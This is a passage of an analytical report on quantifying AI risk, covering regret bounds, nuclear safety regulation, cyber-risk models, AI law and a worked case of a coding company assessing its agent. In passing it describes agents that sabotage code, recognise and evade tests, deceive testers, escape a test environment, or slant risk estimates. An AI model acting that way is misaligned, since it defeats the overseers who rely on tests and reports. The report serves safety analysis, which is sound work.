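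The program handles only small sets of hypotheses, finite outcomes and problems without states, so it could not yet plan the company's access from one period to the next. Aryal and colleagues also say that their regret bounds remain linear, which means the guaranteed limit on total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The limit on average loss per round therefore does not shrink as the agent learns.

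### Regret bounds

Appel and Kosoy prove that better guarantees are possible in theory. In their setting, an agent makes T decisions. Each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to every decision, and nature can pick any member of the set each time, taking account of everything that has happened so far. They define regret as

T × (best guaranteed reward per decision under a true hypothesis) − (expected total reward)

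for the least favourable environment that fits the hypothesis. They do not compare the agent with the best action in hindsight, because earlier work found robust MDPs in which regret by that measure must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. An agent with low regret by their definition also does well when nature is not hostile. Its average reward comes close to, or exceeds, the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers.

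Their algorithm makes a forecast in each round and then picks actions that should either earn nearly as much reward as the hypotheses predict or help tell them apart. The forecasts come from a simulated prediction market in which every hypothesis is a bettor. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would keep winning until it had more than all the money, which is impossible. Another bettor profits whenever the forecasts are too optimistic about reward.

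For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the regret grows no faster than

H × √(S³ × A × T)

apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was H² × (S × A × T²)^(1/3), though one factor of H in it reflects a difference in how large the rewards can be. With a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound rises tenfold and the old one about 22-fold. The new bound depends more heavily on the number of states, so it is an improvement only in long runs. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the difference in rewards, it becomes the lower of the two when T exceeds S⁷ × A. For ten states and two actions, that is 20 million episodes.

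Appel and Kosoy also improve the regret bound for robust linear bandits, in which the hypotheses are points in a space of Z dimensions. The new bound is proportional to Z instead of Z². They did not try to make their algorithm efficient, and it is still unknown whether a fast algorithm can achieve regret that grows only with √T in robust MDPs.

The agent still needs at least one true hypothesis, but that is easier to supply when a hypothesis can leave most of the world unquantified. The company would find it harder to ensure that every episode starts afresh, which the guarantee also requires. As with the safety case based on debate, the guarantee allows some mistakes during learning, so it offers little protection against a permanent compromise. The company would first have to make a compromise reversible, for example by letting the agent work only on copies of its systems that the company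 can wipe and restore.

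## Combining probabilities and worst-case analysis in safety rules

If the coding company lets its agent work only on copies of its systems, it limits the damage from a compromise, however likely one is. American nuclear regulators relied on precautions like this for about twenty years before they had a credible way to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. When they added probabilities to their rules, they kept the precautions.

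### How nuclear regulators came to use both

Early regulators required designers to show that a reactor could survive a list of stipulated accidents, known as design-basis accidents. In the best-known one, the largest pipe carrying cooling water breaks in two at the same moment as outside power fails, along with the one piece of safety equipment whose failure would do the most harm. Even then, the metal casing around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Nobody had to estimate how likely such an accident was. Regulators also required several layers of protection, called defence in depth, so that radioactive material would have to get past the casing, the reactor vessel and the containment building to reach the public.

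One reason for this approach was that engineers lacked usable data and accepted methods until the late 1960s, although officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Even then, some officials hesitated. One of them, Stephen Hanauer, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

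The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen and Saul Levine directed. Their staff drew event trees, which start from a failure such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They also drew fault trees, which start from a failed system and work back to the broken parts that could explain it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100, that path leads to a melted core once in 100,000 years. Adding up all the paths gave a chance of a melted core of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

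After the study drew heavy criticism, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but thought the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". According to an NRC summary of their findings, they also found the study so unclear that reviewers had great difficulty following its reasoning. They still commended its method, as Lewis said in a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*.

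An industry-side report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study had probably overestimated the average risk by a factor of 12, but also found its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. Critics and defenders of the study therefore agreed that it had understated its uncertainty, even though they disagreed about the risk. However, *WASH-1400* (1981) cites another industry report that disputed whether the uncertainty was "greatly" understated.

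In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not consider the estimate of overall risk reliable. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The design rules had drawn attention away from this kind of accident by concentrating on a stipulated worst case, the break of a huge pipe. Rasmussen's staff had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, so their ranking of the dangers was useful even though their estimate of the total was unreliable.

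In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilities more widely "to complement the deterministic approach", as *The evolution of the U.S. nuclear regulatory process* recounts. Under guidance from 1998, an operator who wants to change a plant must preserve defence in depth, keep adequate safety margins, and show that any increase in the chance of core damage is small. Regulators consider an increase of less than 1 in 1 million per year very small, and do not normally allow one above 1 in 100,000. The operator must meet each condition separately, so a tiny calculated risk does not justify leaving out a containment building. Keeping several layers of protection limits the harm to the public if the calculation is wrong. Engineers can also use the calculation to see which layers need the most work.

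### What reactors have and AI agents lack

Reactor engineers could count failures of similar pumps and valves, which gave them the groups of similar cases that Knight's definition of risk requires. A plant's design changes little over decades, so old records remain relevant. Engineers also agree on what counts as core damage, and inspecting a pump does not make it perform better.

AI developers have few of these advantages. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail. Language models work in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide their errors, and make decisions through processes that people cannot easily inspect. Their abilities can also jump from one version to the next, and the harm they do depends on how attackers, users and defenders behave.

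The layers around an AI agent are also more likely to fail together than a reactor's, since an ability that defeats one check may defeat the others. Reactors can have shared weaknesses too. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. But a misaligned agent, unlike a tsunami, might deliberately look for a weakness that the layers share.

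Restricting access is probably the company's closest equivalent to a reactor's containment building. Whatever its aims, an agent without a password to a live system cannot damage that system unless it finds a way around the restriction. The company has to test its access restrictions too, because OpenAI's models found a way out of a test environment in July 2026.

### Two proposals for modelling AI risk

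*Open Problems* compares two leading proposals for putting numbers on AI risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a scenario with a particular kind of attacker, target and method. For each scenario they estimate

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

They do this first for a world without AI assistance and then for AI systems of increasing ability.

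*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to judge when a threat has crossed a line that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. Defences can be variables too, and evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of others. The coding company's earlier calculation, in which one hidden ability defeated both the tests and the code review, was a small Bayesian network.

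The proposals are more alike than their labels suggest, because Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks for their arithmetic. They differ mainly in the questions they are meant to answer. A scenario estimate gives an amount of harm and shows which step of an attack AI makes easier, but it covers only the scenarios someone chose to model. A wider network can better represent shared causes and defences, but it requires many more judgements. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and most combinations will have no data. The arrows in a standard network also cannot form a loop, so it cannot show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

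### A ransomware model from start to finish

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. The most fully described model covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom. Its inputs without AI are as follows.

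| Input | Best estimate | Low and high estimates | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1 and 40 | About 700 ransomware gangs and individuals, narrowed to those that fit the scenario |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 and 500 | Separate calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Set for each step of the attack | Product of the chances at each step |
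| Cost per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.35 million and $1.9 million | Reported ransoms and recovery costs |

Multiplying the best estimates gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year. The chance at each step assumes that the attackers have got through the previous one.

The inputs are very uncertain. With the chance of success fixed at 6.4%, the estimated damage ranges from about $1.7 million a year using all the low estimates to $2.4 billion using all the high ones, some 1,400 times more. Unrelated inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so Murray and colleagues use a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each input and multiplies them. They also check their figures against outside data. If other ransomware criminals earn about as much per person, worldwide ransoms would total roughly $600 million a year, not far from a published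 figure of $813 million for 2024.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part in estimating the effect of AI. They considered hypothetical AI systems that could solve hacking problems from two public benchmarks up to a given difficulty. For each input and difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert gave about 50 sets of estimates. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

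The simulation repeatedly draws one expert at random, with equal probability, and uses that person's estimates throughout. This keeps each expert's views together but also turns disagreement into a single distribution. Suppose eight experts expect $100 million of damage and a ninth expects $2 billion. The average is $311 million, though none of them expects that amount. Something similar seems to have happened in the study, where the average increase in risk was above the middle half of the distribution. Murray and colleagues considered methods that keep a set of probabilities, but noted that these can be computationally demanding.

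The distribution describes uncertainty about average annual damage but leaves out how much damage varies from year to year, so readers cannot use it to find the chance of an exceptionally bad year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate rare, enormous losses and recommend modelling those separately.

The model also assumes the worst case, in which attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, as if no safeguard worked, and defenders do not improve their defences in response. The final dollar figure therefore combines historical data, expert opinion and deliberately pessimistic assumptions, much as a safety case does.

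For the other eight scenarios, a language model playing five different experts estimated AI's effect, and one human expert reviewed the estimates. In the ransomware scenario, where simulated and human experts could be compared, their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger when based on the human estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The strongest AI systems they considered date from 2025, so their "state of the art" results describe models that newer ones have since surpassed.

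### Questions the 2026 workshop left open

*Open Problems* draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who left most of the basic design choices unsettled. One difficulty is that inputs tend to be correlated. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, yet most risk models treat such inputs as independent. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and guessing how each pair is related could add more error than it removes.

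A set of selected scenarios is incomplete, like the managers' list of ways to commit sabotage, so the total risk from those scenarios is closer to a lower bound on the full risk. It can help a company decide which defence to improve first. A regulator checking whether the risk is below a limit needs an upper bound, and the participants knew of no objective test for whether a list of scenarios is long enough.

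Nobody can check a model of an AI catastrophe against past AI catastrophes. The participants suggested testing parts of a model instead, for example by running trials to see how much an AI system helps novice hackers. They also suggested recording every assumption, so that a new attack or a more capable AI system would prompt an update. Building several models on different assumptions may also help. Two models can give different dollar estimates of the damage and still rank the defences in the same order. The ranking was also the most useful part of the reactor study.

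The participants disagreed about using AI models to simulate experts. Simulated experts save time and money, but they are built on the same technology whose danger they estimate, and a sufficiently capable model might slant its answers. One view on who should do the work was that developers should produce the basic risk models and independent bodies should challenge them. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer.

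### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to model serious risks and estimate their probability and severity, using methods that are at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues object that the Code does not say which methods qualify, and that experts do not agree on this. The Code also does not require numbers. A signatory may give a range of percentages and a range of damages in euros, or may describe a risk as "moderate" or as unlikely with a high impact.

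Signatories must also leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for limits in the assessment, such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, and for possible weaknesses in the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be. If the coding company wanted a fourfold margin below its 1% limit, the top of its range could be no higher than 0.25%. Engineers can use experiments with hot metal to set the margin for a reactor's fuel temperature, but the company has no comparable basis for choosing a factor of four instead of two or forty.

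The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and summaries of their risk assessments when they release new frontier models. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. The law defines catastrophe partly in numbers, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but it does not require developers to say how likely such an incident is.

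A developer can therefore comply with both sets of rules using ratings in words, as Anthropic did in August. Developers' own thresholds are mostly verbal too. Jackson and colleagues found phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in the companies' frameworks, although one company, Magic, specified at least a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. A figure like that at least lets an outsider design a test that might prove the company wrong. But requiring a number before anyone can justify one would encourage the false precision that the Lewis review criticised.

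### Evidence before verification

Cotra thinks that much of the discussion about verifying safety cases is premature. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with misaligned models, people were proposing that outside groups check companies' safety cases and their promises to slow down. She replied that companies' claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She thinks the field needs far more evidence, and that outside investigators should produce some of it by forming and testing hypotheses.

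Cotra also wants them to publish as much of it as possible. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately with competitors, so they learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents. Publication would also let scientists with less to gain from fast development take part, and let readers judge whether the evaluators are incompetent or too friendly to the company. She concedes that there are limits. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

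The best reason to use structured arguments is that evidence alone does not show what someone means to conclude from it. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case could use the CrowdStrike accident to challenge its step about stealth because DeepMind had written that step down. Publishing every test transcript would not have exposed the mistake. By contrast, the Lewis group found the reactor study's reasoning so hard to follow that it hampered peer review.

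Cotra's argument is a persuasive reason not to treat an outside group's approval of today's safety cases as proof of safety, but a less persuasive reason to delay writing them. A developer that sets out its argument now can mark the claims that lack evidence, and investigators can start with those. Murray and colleagues similarly see risk models and safety cases as complementary, since a model's estimates can support a safety case's claim that the developer has identified the main hazards.

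Publishing a detailed model of misuse, such as a cyberattack, could help an attacker, so many workshop participants favoured publishing the model's general structure and giving the sensitive details only to trusted bodies. Evidence about whether a company's own agent deceives its testers is less risky to publish, though it may still reveal commercial secrets or weaknesses in monitoring.

### Three lines in one report

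The coding company can follow the NRC's practice of applying each condition separately. Its report would have separate lines for what it has measured, what it believes and what it assumes.

| Line | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | No sabotage in 3 million test tasks, which supports a rate of at most 1 in 1 million on tasks like these | Test logs, assuming that reviewers would notice sabotage |
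| Range | A 0.1% to 2.4% chance that the agent is sabotage-prone, if it cannot recognise the tests | Starting probabilities of 1% to 20%, and a test suite that catches 90% of such agents |
| Worst-case branch | If the agent can recognise the tests, ignore them and assume sabotage within the year. The loss is up to $20 million with full access or $2 million with restricted access | Stipulated behaviour, with the loss limited by access controls |

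The managers could get the range in other ways, such as conservative Bayesian inference. The worst-case branch works like a design-basis accident, in that it sets the size of a loss the company must be able to survive but doesn't assign that loss a probability.

Each line has its own requirement. Suppose the managers require a test record with no sabotage, a range whose top is below 1%, and a worst-case loss of no more than $5 million, the most the company could absorb. The agent meets the first requirement but not the second. A second clean test suite would lower the range to between 0.01% and 0.25%, and the company could then use the agent with restricted access. No number of clean suites would justify full access, because the possible loss would still be $20 million.

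Meeting these requirements does not guarantee that the agent is worth using, so the managers still have to compare the options. With the payoffs they used earlier, restricted deployment loses $352,000 a year on average if the agent can recognise the tests and the chance that it is sabotage-prone is really 20%.

Now suppose an analyst wants a single figure. The analyst picks a starting probability of 5%, which clean tests lower to 0.52% if the agent cannot recognise them. With a 10% chance that it can, and sabotage certain from a sabotage-prone agent, the annual chance of sabotage is

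0.9 × 0.52% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.97%

This is just within the 1% limit, and multiplying it by $20 million gives an expected loss of about $194,000 with full access.

The agent passes only because the analyst chose a starting probability of 5%. Starting at 1% would have given 0.19%, and starting at 20% would have given 4.2%. The single figure is also misleading about the value of further testing. A second clean suite would lower it to about 0.55%, but more suites of the same kind would hardly lower it further, because 0.5 percentage points come from the possibility that the agent recognises the tests. The expected loss also doesn't show how large the loss could be. A 19.4% chance of losing $1 million has the same expected loss of $194,000, but the company could survive losing $1 million much more easily than losing $20 million.

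A combined figure can still help the managers compare options, as long as the separate lines appear beside it. Without them, readers could not tell why the figure had changed. If next year's figure were 1.5%, the managers might have raised the chance that the agent recognises tests from 10% to 22%. They should then make the tests more realistic. Or they might have raised their starting probability from 5% to 7.6%, and they would then need better evidence about the agent's aims. Readers of Anthropic's reports faced the same problem when its rating rose from "very low" to "low".
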